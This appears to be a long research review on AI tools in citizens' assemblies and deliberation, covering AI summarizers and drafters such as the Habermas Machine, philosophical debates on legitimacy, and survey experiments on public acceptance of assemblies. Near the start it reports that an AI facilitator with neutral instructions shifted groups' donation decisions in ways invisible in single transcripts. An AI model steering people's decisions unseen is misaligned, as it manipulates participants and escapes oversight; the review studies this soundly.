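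However, a facilitator with neutral instructions can still influence a group's decisions, and this is rarely visible in a single transcript. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations by comparing hundreds of discussions with and without a facilitator. Someone reading one log would have seen a polite summary of a member's suggestion. Members may also not want their comments published, and publishing detailed instructions could help people trick the system. Nobody appears to have tested whether outside readers can detect steering from logs.

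Disclosing that a text came from AI does even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by almost 10 points out of 100. The effect was about 1 point smaller when the label named an AI author rather than a human one, a difference within the margin of error. That margin also makes a reduction of more than about 3 points unlikely, so this is better evidence that labels have little effect than most null results would be.

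Organisers who run several models on the same material can catch one model's omissions. If two drafts mention night buses and a third does not, somebody can check the material. But models often make the same mistake, which would give organisers false reassurance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

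Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models share wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would choose the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one treats as independence. The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Even independent experts' errors would be somewhat correlated, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

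Still, buying from several companies does not guarantee different perspectives. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers can overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring the models' behaviour instead. *Large Means Left* (2025) found a left-leaning bias in the models it tested with German political statements, with no significant difference by country of origin. Comparing an American model with a Chinese one could therefore miss this bias. By contrast, when four models named the main argument of comments on food assistance, they almost never all agreed, and an official cannot tell which label is right by comparing them.

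Outside audits can find patterns that no participant would notice. Unlike most of these checks, an outside audit has been tried on a real consultation, Canada's consultation on AI. But an audit cannot find an option that nobody submitted, and it comes too late for members who have already voted on a misleading draft.

Auditors should also be careful about using AI to conduct audits. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models' answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts mistakes it would also make. An audit by the supplier's own model would be most prone to this problem.

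Weinberg proposes a stricter rule that would bar public bodies from using a summarizer unless it protects rare and dissenting views as well as human summarizers do. The rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it until researchers measure how many such views human summarizers lose. An auditor could run a simpler test now. Before an assembly begins, the auditor would give the system the same set of opinions twice, reversing the numbers for and against the second time, and check whether it treats a minority of opponents as well as it treats a minority of supporters.

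## Whether agreement written by a machine counts as deliberation

Someone could object to an assembly's final text because a machine wrote it, even if an auditor finds no bias in the software, the summary includes every minority view and a large majority of members approve the text. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, raises this problem about laws and court opinions that legislators and judges draft with AI. Avery calls transparency, accuracy and accountability "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether law shaped by AI can have the normative legitimacy of law that people make.

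Whether agreement written by a machine counts as deliberation depends on why any decision deserves acceptance. Philosophers give at least three reasons, and software that does well by one standard can do badly by another.

### Three grounds for legitimacy

Deliberative democrats hold that citizens owe one another reasons for laws because laws coerce people. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont argues that people can see a law as their own only if others have justified it to them with reasons they can reasonably accept, so outvoting them or being right is not enough. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont gives the example of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving and owes him an answer to the arguments he actually makes, even if she is certain that he is wrong.

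Legitimacy can also rest on authorization and accountability, meaning that people chose the decision-makers or can remove them. Citizens' assemblies are already weak on both, since nobody elects the members or can vote them out. In France, elected deputies made up for this by passing the law on assisted dying.

The third ground is quality. On this view, a decision deserves acceptance if the process behind it tends to produce good decisions, for example because the people involved are well informed and listen to counterarguments.

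| | AI facilitator | AI summarizer | AI drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give one another reasons | Members still argue with each other | Other groups learn people's reasons only if the summary includes them | Members stop answering each other if they write only to the software |
| Authorization and accountability | Little changes if a named organiser answers for the settings | Members can rarely check what is missing | Much depends on whether members can amend or reject the text |
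| Quality of the decision | Finnish participants learned nearly as much with software as with human moderators | Rare but important arguments may disappear | Approval does not show that a statement is right |

Members can still justify their views to one another when a machine writes the text. Legislators can deliberate over bills that officials drafted, and members of the French climate convention could deliberate over measures that lawyers rewrote. Whether members argue about the content before adopting it matters more than who wrote it. They can still do this if an AI drafts the text from a real discussion and returns it to them for more argument. If the draft contains a reason that nobody gave, a member can still adopt that reason and defend it against objections.

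The quality argument is the most favourable to AI, but it may justify more than its supporters intend. Lafont points out that if an assembly deserves power because it decides well, a panel of experts deserves it more whenever the panel would decide better. The same reasoning applies to a machine, so organisers who defend an AI-written statement only by its quality have no good answer to a proposal to leave out the citizens.

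### Submitting opinions and ranking texts

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine reduces participants to producing opinions and evaluating texts. They do both in private, so nobody has to defend an opinion to someone who rejects it. Palomo Hernández attributes any convergence of opinion to the machine's prediction of what people will accept, since participants have not argued with one another.

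Palomo Hernández also thinks DeepMind misunderstood Habermas, the philosopher it named the system after. Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but he does not expect them to reach it, and even calls consensus "unattainable". He also thinks people must remain free to challenge any outcome and the procedure that produced it. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, always picks a winning statement, even if the group's positions are irreconcilable.

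Palomo Hernández's criticism of the discussion questions has little bearing on the Habermas Machine itself, because organisers could use the machine on questions that citizens chose, as the paper acknowledges. The criticism is that a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, which included horoscopes but not the regulation of big technology companies.

The best reply to the main criticism is that the system is only one part of a larger process. Tessler and colleagues assume that live discussion happens elsewhere, perhaps with a human moderator. They describe the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject. A statement could even identify where the group agrees and disagrees, giving members an agenda for their next discussion.

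This is a good defence of a possible system, but the evidence comes from a different one. Participants in the 2024 experiments never talked to one another, so the results don't show whether people would approve of the statements as much after arguing face to face. The problem of forced agreement is easier to fix. Organisers could set a threshold, such as the French convention's 66%, and report that the group did not agree if no statement reached it.

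### Whether friction between people is valuable

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in isolated pods who develop policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. He argues that this would remove the most valuable part of deliberation, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others care about, and dealing with them directly can build respect. The 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The machine may have produced wording that everybody could accept without addressing the underlying conflict.

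Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet have little chance to build trust and empathy. But they point out that people may be more honest when nobody else in the group can judge them. They consider it an empirical question whether people need personal relationships to produce a good proposal that they continue to accept.

Software that reduces friction in discussions may do some good as well as some harm, because friction can help people understand one another but can also let the most forceful win. Human-run discussions provide examples of both. After a weekend together in Dallas, Republicans and Democrats felt considerably warmer towards each other. But in Magdeburg, one man in the group without a facilitator talked more than his share, and at the French climate convention a few angry members ended the discussion of a carbon tax that many others supported.

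Slow deliberation can also harm people who take no part in it. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others in the United States spent 20 years revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules were widely praised, but the old ones still applied to patients in the meantime. AI could have helped only if discussion and drafting caused much of the delay, which the example does not show.

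### Whether technical fixes take the politics out

Palomo Hernández and Oleart object that AI makes assemblies less political. They argue that the real problem with assemblies is that they consult individuals and sideline the parties, trade unions and social movements that can put pressure on a government. Enthusiasts, in their view, treat the problems of assemblies as technical ones, such as cost and size. They argue that adding AI would let more individuals take part without giving them more power.

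Farrell and Han argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that deliberation among people chosen by lot is only one aspect of a healthy democracy. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell describes democracy as a struggle over power and resources. He hopes democratic institutions can moderate this struggle, since disinterested debate will not replace it.

Political organisations could use the same tools, however, and Tessler and colleagues suggest using AI mediation to draft a party's platform or to help parties negotiate the wording of a law. An assembly also does not necessarily end political conflict. In France, members of parliament still disagreed about assisted dying long after the convention had voted.

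The objection is more convincing for large, cheap consultations. A ministry that can quickly get a polished statement from 10,000 individuals may feel less need to negotiate with a union. The union can call a strike if the ministry ignores it, which is harder for 10,000 people who may not know one another. In that case, AI would increase participation but reduce the public's bargaining power.

### Whether it is enough to leave decisions to people

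Enríquez and colleagues distinguish deliberation from adding up people's existing preferences, because people who deliberate reflect, justify their views to one another and sometimes change their minds. By this standard, software that only processes citizens' submissions does not produce deliberation, even if it summarizes their opinions perfectly accurately.

AI may also affect the citizens themselves. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly asks what people might lose or gain when they deliberate with machines, and notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how AI affects civic education and the experience of being a citizen. Enríquez and colleagues worry that people who let a language model form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves.

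Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI should support deliberation while people exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions. AI could make information easier to find, for example, but should not speed up the work of understanding other people's views. They also recommend that AI help should be optional, that people should check what it writes, and that it should offer several options instead of one.

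Enríquez and colleagues make a strong case for AI facilitators but a weak one for AI drafters. They favour AI that discovers agreement among positions people have expressed, and warn that AI that generates consensus statements "risks substituting" for deliberation. Polis, which counts votes on participants' own statements, fits their standard much better than the Habermas Machine does, although they cite the Habermas Machine too as an example of AI that identifies agreement. They would also keep language models at a distance from formal democratic decisions, so it is unclear whether an official assembly could use one to draft its recommendations. Tessler and colleagues see a generated statement as a useful proposal, so the two main replies to the critics conflict on drafting.

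Whether members argue before they see a draft probably matters more than whether the software finds or writes the statement. If members first argue among themselves, then receive several drafts and argue about those, they still have to justify their choice to one another. If the software writes a single draft before any discussion, members may spend their time correcting its sentences without asking whether the compromise is the right one, even if they have the final vote.

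### Why outsiders should accept the result

In her best-known objection, Lafont asks why citizens who did not take part in a mini-public should obey it when it has the power to make binding decisions. The objection applies even to assemblies that use no AI. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, considers it one of the more persuasive criticisms of such bodies.

Supporters of mini-publics usually answer that the members have studied the issue and that they resemble the rest of the population. Lafont argues that these two answers undermine each other, because learning and discussion change the members' opinions. By the time they decide, their opinions no longer resemble those of people who haven't studied or discussed the issue.

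There is also usually a minority that heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, so people outside the assembly cannot assume that they themselves would have joined the majority. As Lafont points out, somebody who trusts Planned Parenthood on reproductive health cannot also trust the opposite advice of the Pro-Life Action League. A representative sample contains people who agree with each organization.

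Lafont calls accepting such a decision "blind deference". In her 2020 reply to critics, she specifies that deference is blind if people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. She accepts that people who know nothing about a technical subject can defer to someone who shares their values. Deference can still be blind when people have good reason to think a decision-maker is competent, if they have no reason to expect it to share their values. This would be the position of an outsider who trusts an AI-run assembly because its software passed every audit. Freely choosing to defer does not solve the problem, because people could also freely choose a dictator.

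Fishkin replies that governments have to listen to somebody, and that the considered opinion of a representative sample is a better guide than an ordinary poll. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan. Support for moving to privately invested individual accounts fell from 69% before deliberation to 29% afterwards, because participants did not want to bear the investment risk. Outsiders can find out why people changed their minds, so they don't have to follow this result blindly.

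The figures support a stronger argument than the one Fishkin makes. If 69 of every 100 participants supported the accounts at first and only 29 did at the end, at least 40 of the original 69 supporters (58%) must have changed their minds. Since most participants who started out in favor abandoned that view, an outsider who likes the idea has some reason to expect that they would have done so too.

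It is only a weak reason, however, because an outsider who is comfortable with financial risk may have more in common with those who did not change their minds. Lafont also answers the point about reasons. Once outsiders examine the arguments and agree with them, they are trusting their own judgement and no longer need to defer to the mini-public.

Lafont would welcome this, because she wants minorities to be able to use a mini-public's findings to challenge majority opinion and reopen public debate. She therefore disagrees with Fishkin mainly about whether a mini-public should have binding power before the wider public has been persuaded. That disagreement matters less for advisory assemblies such as the French ones, although advice that a government adopts automatically would be close to a binding decision.

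### Whether AI weakens Lafont's objection by including more people

Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to have nearly everyone deliberate. In 2004, he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the government would pay citizens to discuss politics in local meetings. Each meeting of about 500 people would split into groups of a dozen or so. Fishkin now thinks that much of this could happen online, with software running the groups. If almost everyone took part, hardly anybody would have to accept the result of a discussion that excluded them.

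Using AI to enlarge a citizens' assembly from 150 members to 100,000 would still exclude 99.8% of the adults in a country with 50 million of them.

A larger random sample could also help outsiders by showing how people like them responded. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population. An assembly of 150 would include seven or eight of its members, so an estimate of the group's opinion would have a margin of error of roughly 36 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 would include about 500, for a margin of about 4 points. Outsiders could then see whether people with similar circumstances and starting opinions had changed their minds, which would make deference better informed. An online process open to all volunteers would lose this advantage.

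Even universal participation would not fully meet Lafont's objection, because she considers deferring to a majority of all citizens just as blind as deferring to a majority of a random sample. People who take part get a say, but their arguments may go unanswered, as they would in a system where millions of people each write a paragraph to a machine. Millions of small discussion groups would do better, because members would at least have to answer one another.

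AI could also strengthen the objection. Outsiders already have to ask what they would have thought after hearing the evidence. If the software influenced the members' opinions, as AI facilitators seem to have done in the experiment on charitable donations, outsiders also have to ask whether they would have reached the same view without the software. Human facilitators can cause the same problem.

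Fishkin argues that Lafont's own proposal does not include many people either. It relies partly on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, which very few ever use. Lafont says she requires only that citizens have equal, effective and continuing opportunities to influence decisions, not that everyone participate directly. That standard is reasonable, but a right to sue does not meet it if most people cannot afford a lawyer.

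### What evidence could settle

Researchers could test several factual claims in these disputes. For example, to find out whether friction matters, they could randomly assign people to talk face to face or to communicate only through an AI drafter. They could then measure how much participants respect one another and, months later, whether those who lost still accept the result.

Another experiment could test Palomo Hernández's explanation of why opinions converge. Some participants would read a group statement with its supporting reasons, while others would see only its conclusion and how many people agreed. If both groups changed their opinions by the same amount, conformity would be a more plausible explanation than persuasion. Long-term studies could check whether people who often use AI to form political opinions become worse at arguing without it, and whether governments that adopt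 these tools negotiate less with unions and other organisations.

If all these studies favoured AI, someone who cares only about the quality of decisions would have little left to object to. Palomo Hernández could still object that the participants never justified their views to one another, and Lafont could object that most citizens had no part in the decision. Their objections would be compatible with the evidence, because both think that citizens owe one another something that good results cannot replace.

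Calling a question empirical can involve a value judgement. When Tessler and colleagues ask whether trust and empathy are needed for a good proposal and its lasting acceptance, they treat trust and empathy as means to those ends. Someone who values respect between citizens for its own sake would consider its loss a harm even if the proposal were excellent and everyone accepted it.

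## When the wider public accepts an assembly's recommendation

Surveys can measure whether outsiders accept an assembly's recommendation, though philosophers disagree about whether they should. Researchers concentrate on decision losers, the people who did not get the option they wanted. Winners tend to accept a decision however it was made, so researchers learn little about the process from their answers. Governments also most need acceptance from losers, who have to obey a law they oppose.

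Procedural fairness theory, from social psychology, predicts that people feel more obliged to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. An assembly might help by giving ordinary citizens a voice, though nearly everyone has that voice only through members they did not choose and will never meet.

### Losing with and without an assembly

Most of the evidence comes from scenario experiments, in which people read randomly varied accounts of an imaginary decision and then rate it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (*Scaling Up?*, 2022) ran one in Ireland, where several national citizens' assemblies have made the idea familiar. They asked 1,309 citizens whether the country should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, which would replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. Each participant then read that Ireland had decided against their view, rejecting the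 scheme if they supported it and adopting it if they opposed it.

A third of respondents read that no assembly had considered the question. Another third read that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, but that the final decision went against the recommendation. The rest read that an assembly had recommended against what they wanted and that the final decision followed its advice. In half of the scenarios parliament made the final decision, and in the other half voters made it in a referendum.

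Respondents answered three questions about fairness, such as "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was taken?", and two about their willingness to accept the decision. The table shows how much each feature raised the 0-to-10 ratings. When parliament decided without an assembly, fairness averaged about 4.8 and acceptance about 5.6.

| | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Any assembly | +0.70 | +0.36 |
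| Assembly whose advice the decision followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice the decision went against | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When a decision went against an assembly's advice, the assembly increased the perceived fairness of the process by only about half as much as when the decision followed its advice, and it had almost no effect on acceptance. Whether parliament or the voters overruled the assembly made no detectable difference. A referendum increased both perceived fairness and acceptance more than an assembly did, even one whose advice was followed, so it is a more effective tool for a government that only wants losers to accept a decision.

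The benefit appeared only among people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 out of 10 or lower. Those with more trust gave similar ratings with or without an assembly, even when the decision followed its advice. Germann and colleagues find this encouraging because assemblies seem to reassure the people most dissatisfied with politics. The result also suggests that an assembly will add little perceived legitimacy where most people already trust their politicians.

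It is harder to say why following the assembly's advice helped. When a government follows that advice, the assembly has always disagreed with the people who lose. Losers may respect a government that listens to citizens, or they may find it easier to accept defeat when other ordinary people have studied the question and decided against them. They did not simply come to agree with the outcome, because respondents were equally likely to change their minds about basic income in every version of the scenario.

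### When ignoring an assembly is worse than not holding one

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports an experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in which ignoring an assembly's recommendations did harm. The 3,102 participants ranked eight transport measures and then read mock newspaper articles. In some articles, the Flemish government asked 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million, and they recommended two measures. The government then adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison articles, it made the decision without an assembly.

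When the government ignored the advice, ratings of fairness were 0.64 points lower on a seven-point scale than with no assembly, and acceptance was 0.53 points lower on the same kind of scale. Trust in the Flemish government also fell by about a quarter of a point. The Flemish figures in the table are multiplied by 10/6 to match the Irish scale, since a seven-point scale has six steps. The Irish figures here cover only decisions by parliament, which are closer to the Flemish scenario.

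| Change compared with no assembly | Fairness, Ireland | Fairness, Flanders | Acceptance, Ireland | Acceptance, Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Advice ignored | +0.3 (not significant) | −1.1 | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |

Following an assembly's advice had almost the same effect in both places. Only the effect of ignoring it differed between the experiments, and the difference was too large to be due to chance.

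The comparison groups may explain part of the difference between the Irish and Flemish results. In Ireland, everyone first read that the question could go to an assembly, and the comparison group then learned that it had not. They may have felt denied one, which would lower the baseline and make even an ignored assembly look good. The Flemish comparison articles did not mention an assembly. But a lower baseline should also have made the gain from following an assembly's advice look larger in Ireland than in Flanders, and the two gains were about the same.

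The studies also differ in whether the assembly agreed with the respondent. In the Irish study, the ignored assembly always did, and losers may have taken some comfort from its support. In the Flemish study, the assembly recommended measures that the researchers had drawn at random, so many respondents did not have that comfort. The Flemish sample also included winners, but this probably does not explain the gap, because an ignored assembly seemed to reduce acceptance more among people who liked the final measures less.

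Neither experiment can separate these explanations, but the choice of baseline matters in practice. Where assemblies are rare, most people compare an ignored assembly with ordinary government, as the Flemish respondents did. A minister who commissions a first assembly without intending to follow it therefore risks ending up worse off than one who never commissions any. The Irish baseline is more realistic where assemblies are routine, because people may resent not getting one.

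Governments often adopt only some of an assembly's proposals, so the Flemish result on partial adoption is the most relevant to them. When the government adopted one of the two measures, support was still slightly lower than with no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points out of seven. Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted this and treat it as exploratory. Adopting one proposal out of two may also look less generous than adopting 75 out of 150. Neither experiment tested whether a good explanation for rejecting a proposal reduces the loss of support, or what happens when a government ignores one assembly after another.

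### When the members look unrepresentative

People may also reject a recommendation because of who made it. According to Van Dijk, Pow and Marien's *How minipublics can help democracy*, outsiders who see an assembly's members as "people like them" are more supportive of the assembly and its outcomes. The lottery is meant to produce such a group, but most invited people decline.

| | Share of invited people who agreed to take part | Share of selected people who turned up |
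|---|---|---|
| G1000, Belgium | 3% | 70% |
| Citizens' assembly on electoral reform, British Columbia | 7% | 63% |
| Civic Forum, Netherlands | 8% | 52% |

Low response rates are harmless if the people who accept resemble those who refuse, but when few people accept, a small difference in acceptance rates between supporters and opponents of a proposal can skew the pool substantially. Suppose a country is evenly split on a proposal and organisers invite 5,000 supporters and 5,000 opponents. If 6% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents accept, the pool contains 300 supporters and 200 opponents. Supporters then make up 60% of the pool but only 50% of the population. Quotas help only if they cover opinions on the proposal or traits that predict those opinions.

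Chance adds to the problem. In a perfectly random assembly of 100 people from the same country, the share of supporters would have a standard deviation of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

If the public is evenly split on a proposal, the share of supporters in a randomly selected assembly of 100 has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the assembly would over-represent one side by at least that much about a third of the time. If AI made it affordable to run an assembly of 10,000, the standard deviation would fall to half a point, but this would not correct the bias from supporters being keener to attend.

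A second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people, tested how much such imbalances matter to outsiders. It used the same basic-income proposal, and parliament again always decided against the respondent. When the scenario included an assembly, the assembly had recommended the same decision. When respondents read that the assembly closely mirrored the population, their ratings of fairness and acceptance each rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 60% of a standard deviation. The gain was larger than in the first experiment, perhaps because this scenario stressed how well the members matched the public.

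The gain roughly halved, to 0.08, when people who disagreed with the respondent were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing university graduates by 5 points also cut the gain in fairness to 0.09 and the gain in acceptance to 0.05. Graduates reacted much as everyone else did, so people were not just asking for more members like themselves.

This evidence suggests that an imbalance in members' opinions, of a size that often arises by chance, would remove about half of an assembly's benefit among people who wanted a different outcome. The effect depends on outsiders knowing about the imbalance, and they rarely do. Organisers seldom select members by opinion, and newspapers seldom report how an assembly's initial views compared with the public's.

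Even when people learn that an assembly's members don't mirror the population, they may not mind much. During Luxembourg's climate assembly in 2022, researchers told each of several random groups of residents a different true fact about its members. One group learned, for example, that 80% of the members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60% of the population. Another learned that 40% had a master's degree, compared with 30% of the population. None of the six facts significantly changed residents' average willingness to accept whatever the assembly would recommend.

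Some people did react when a fact contradicted what they already thought. Residents who had supported the assembly became less willing to accept its proposals when they learned that it had too many government supporters, too many people with pro-climate views or too few people with little education. Doubters became more willing, by half a point out of 10, when they learned that it had the right proportion of Luxembourg nationals. These four results come from twelve comparisons, and none is strong on its own.

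The most likely reason for the contrast with Ireland is timing. The Luxembourg residents did not yet know what the assembly would propose, whereas the Irish respondents knew that their assembly had recommended against their position and that their opponents had extra seats. People who have just lost have a reason to question an assembly's membership. An unbalanced assembly may therefore attract little criticism until it recommends something controversial and opponents look for grounds to dismiss it.

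### How people reacted to real assemblies

The same Luxembourg assembly also provides a test with real proposals. Its 100 members wrote 56 recommendations. *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, by Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,777 residents about five of the more ambitious ones, conducted after parliament had debated the recommendations. The five included cutting livestock numbers, raising taxes on fossil fuels and lowering speed limits. Respondents rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how acceptable it would be for the authorities to carry it out. Acceptability averaged only 4.0 out of 10.

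Agreement with the proposals was by far the best predictor of acceptance. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.88 points more acceptance. People's opinion of citizens' assemblies as a process made no significant difference overall, but among those who disliked the proposals, people who thought more highly of assemblies were more willing to see the proposals carried out. This fits the Irish scenarios.

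The figure of 0.88 probably understates how much the process matters. The two questions are nearly the same, since few people who oppose a tax would call it acceptable, and respondents answered them on consecutive screens. The result for losers also has a weakness that the scenario experiments avoid, because people's opinions of assemblies were not assigned at random. Those who think well of assemblies may simply be more trusting or more willing to compromise. Paulis and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but they cannot have measured them all.

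American voters have been less impressed by mini-publics. In a citizens' initiative review, a small group chosen by lot studies a proposal before a popular vote and writes a short guide for voters. For *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) surveyed people in California, Massachusetts and the Portland area of Oregon during trials of the method in 2018. Only 25% would trust a mini-public to make decisions on behalf of the wider public, while 39% would not and the rest were unsure. Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats. Poorer people and people of colour were slightly more trusting than richer and white people, although the researchers had expected marginalised groups to be warier.

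None of the procedural details tested in California raised trust. The researchers randomly varied whether people read that the members were randomly selected, met for four days, heard from advocates on both sides or could consult independent experts. Mentioning the advocates may have lowered trust. Organisers regard balanced testimony as a safeguard, but some voters may have taken it as a sign that interest groups were involved.

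Yet reading the group's statement improved voters' knowledge and could change how they intended to vote, largely regardless of how much they trusted mini-publics. This fits Lafont's point that outsiders who weigh the arguments themselves need not defer to the assembly. An assembly can therefore influence people who do not accept its authority, provided they read its reasons.

The distrust also depends on how much power people imagine a mini-public having. Some of the survey's questions were about bodies that could force officials to vote on a law. Bächtiger's *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* found, in experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, that people liked mini-publics moderately well but were very reluctant to give them binding power. They also wanted conditions such as a large membership or a large majority behind each recommendation. On this evidence, an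 assembly that passes proposals with 51% support would have more trouble convincing outsiders than one that requires 66%.

Political division seems to make only a small difference to how legitimate people consider a mini-public. In *The perceived legitimacy of deliberative minipublics*, van Dijk, Turkenburg and Pow surveyed 932 people in Northern Ireland about a real mini-public on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. People with more polarized views considered it slightly less legitimate than moderates did, but even they did not necessarily reject it.

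### Reading the statement or reading the news

Few outsiders read an assembly's own report. In Finnish Lapland, a citizens' jury of 33 residents spent two weekends discussing how to manage the region's forests as the climate changes, and wrote a statement with ten recommendations. About four months later, Leino, Jäske and Setälä randomly assigned people in the region to read the full statement, a real news story about it, or nothing, and compared the answers of 851 people (*Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, 2025).

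| | Statement | News story | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to factual questions | 43% | 38% | 38% |
| Sure that young forests are the best carbon stores (false) | 11.8% | 19.8% | 9.8% |
| Legitimacy of current forest policy (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

People who read the statement learned a little, while those who read the news story did no better overall than people who had read nothing. Among the story's readers, the share who were confidently wrong about young forests doubled. The headline was about the jury's wish to limit felling of young forests, and readers may have concluded that these forests store the most carbon.

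The news story also lowered the perceived legitimacy of forest policy, whereas the statement left it unchanged. Leino and colleagues suspect that the story's focus on the most controversial proposals turned readers against the status quo. But they measured opinions of existing policy, not of the jury. The jury had called for changes to that policy, so readers who became more critical of it may have understood the message correctly. A recommendation can gain support while lowering opinions of the government's record, and an official who commissions an assembly to improve the government's standing should expect this.

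The experiment cannot show whether the effect came from the news story's length, its selection of proposals or its source. Most outsiders will see only a short version, whether a journalist or an AI writes it. These summaries need checking for mistakes like the one about young forests, because a summary can report a recommendation accurately and still leave readers with a false belief about the reason for it.

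### How far to trust the scenarios

Scenario experiments are good at isolating causes because a researcher can easily change one sentence of a scenario, whereas no government would agree to ignore half of its assemblies at random. The results have also been fairly consistent, since experiments in two countries on different subjects found similar gains when the authorities followed an assembly's advice. For other decision methods, such as referendums, the results of scenario experiments have generally matched those of field experiments and studies of real decisions.

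The size of the effects is less reliable, because everyone given a scenario hears about the assembly. In Lapland, 72 of the 423 people in the comparison group (17%) had read the jury's statement or heard of the jury before the survey. If learning about a successful assembly raises losers' ratings of fairness by 1 point out of 10 but only 17% of losers learn about it, the average rises by 0.17 points. Even in Ireland, where about two thirds of voters have heard of the assembly that considered abortion, the average gain would be a third smaller than in a scenario.

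People also forget what they read about an assembly. Shortly after reading the first Irish scenario, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had taken part, and only about 40% could recall the whole process and its outcome. The effects were similar among those who remembered everything, so inattention does not undermine the experiment. But someone who skims an article about a real assembly is unlikely to remember more than these respondents did, and will have forgotten much of it by the time a law passes.

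The decision was also imaginary, so none of the Irish respondents had to pay higher taxes for a basic income they opposed, and no party campaigned to convince them that the assembly was rigged. People on the losing side of a real decision face both, which could weaken their acceptance considerably. On the other hand, a real assembly gets months of coverage in which its members can explain themselves on television, and a paragraph in a survey cannot reproduce that.

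The scenarios are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much an assembly will gain. Losers have to know the assembly took place, believe its membership was not stacked against them, and see the authorities act on its advice. Even then, many will judge the recommendation mainly by whether they like it, as people did in Luxembourg. Those who already trust politicians may not care that an assembly was involved.

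A stronger test would be to survey the same people before a real assembly starts, after it reports and again after the government responds, and to record each time what they have heard about it. The Luxembourg researchers surveyed residents three times, the last time two months after the assembly's final report. That is too early to tell whether people on the losing side still accept a decision once it takes effect.

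## Whether people accept deliberation run by AI

The surveys of outsiders covered only assemblies run by people. If software does part of the work, outsiders may judge the result differently, and some people may refuse to take part. People decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried the software, so their expectations matter even if most of those who try it like it.

### What Germans expect

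For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data so that any later changes would be visible.

Respondents each read short descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, chosen at random from a set of twelve. Three were attributed to AI and three to humans. The full set included choosing participants and topics, summarizing contributions, mapping arguments, combining opinions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part and answered five questions about quality, such as whether the process would be fair and whether they would trust it. The table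 shows the share of ratings above the midpoint.

| | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expects good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Average ratings of both interest and quality were about 0.3 points lower for AI. This "AI penalty" is smaller than some existing divides. For example, people who enjoy hard thinking were more interested in deliberating, whoever did the tasks. People one standard deviation above average on that trait rated their interest about 0.55 points higher than people one standard deviation below.

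Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that processes information and arguments, the work researchers most want it to do. But they rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch find this odd because they consider AI better suited to mapping arguments than to checking facts. Respondents may accept AI more readily for fact-checking because a fact-check has a right answer, whereas writing a summary involves deciding whose views to include.

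The researchers also asked the 761 people who had at least once shown almost no interest to explain why. Of these, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. A language model sorted the answers into categories, so these shares are approximate.

### A different set of volunteers

The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as a risk to society. It was smaller among those who saw benefits in AI, and among those who thought it could develop a personality, a sense of humour or morals. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

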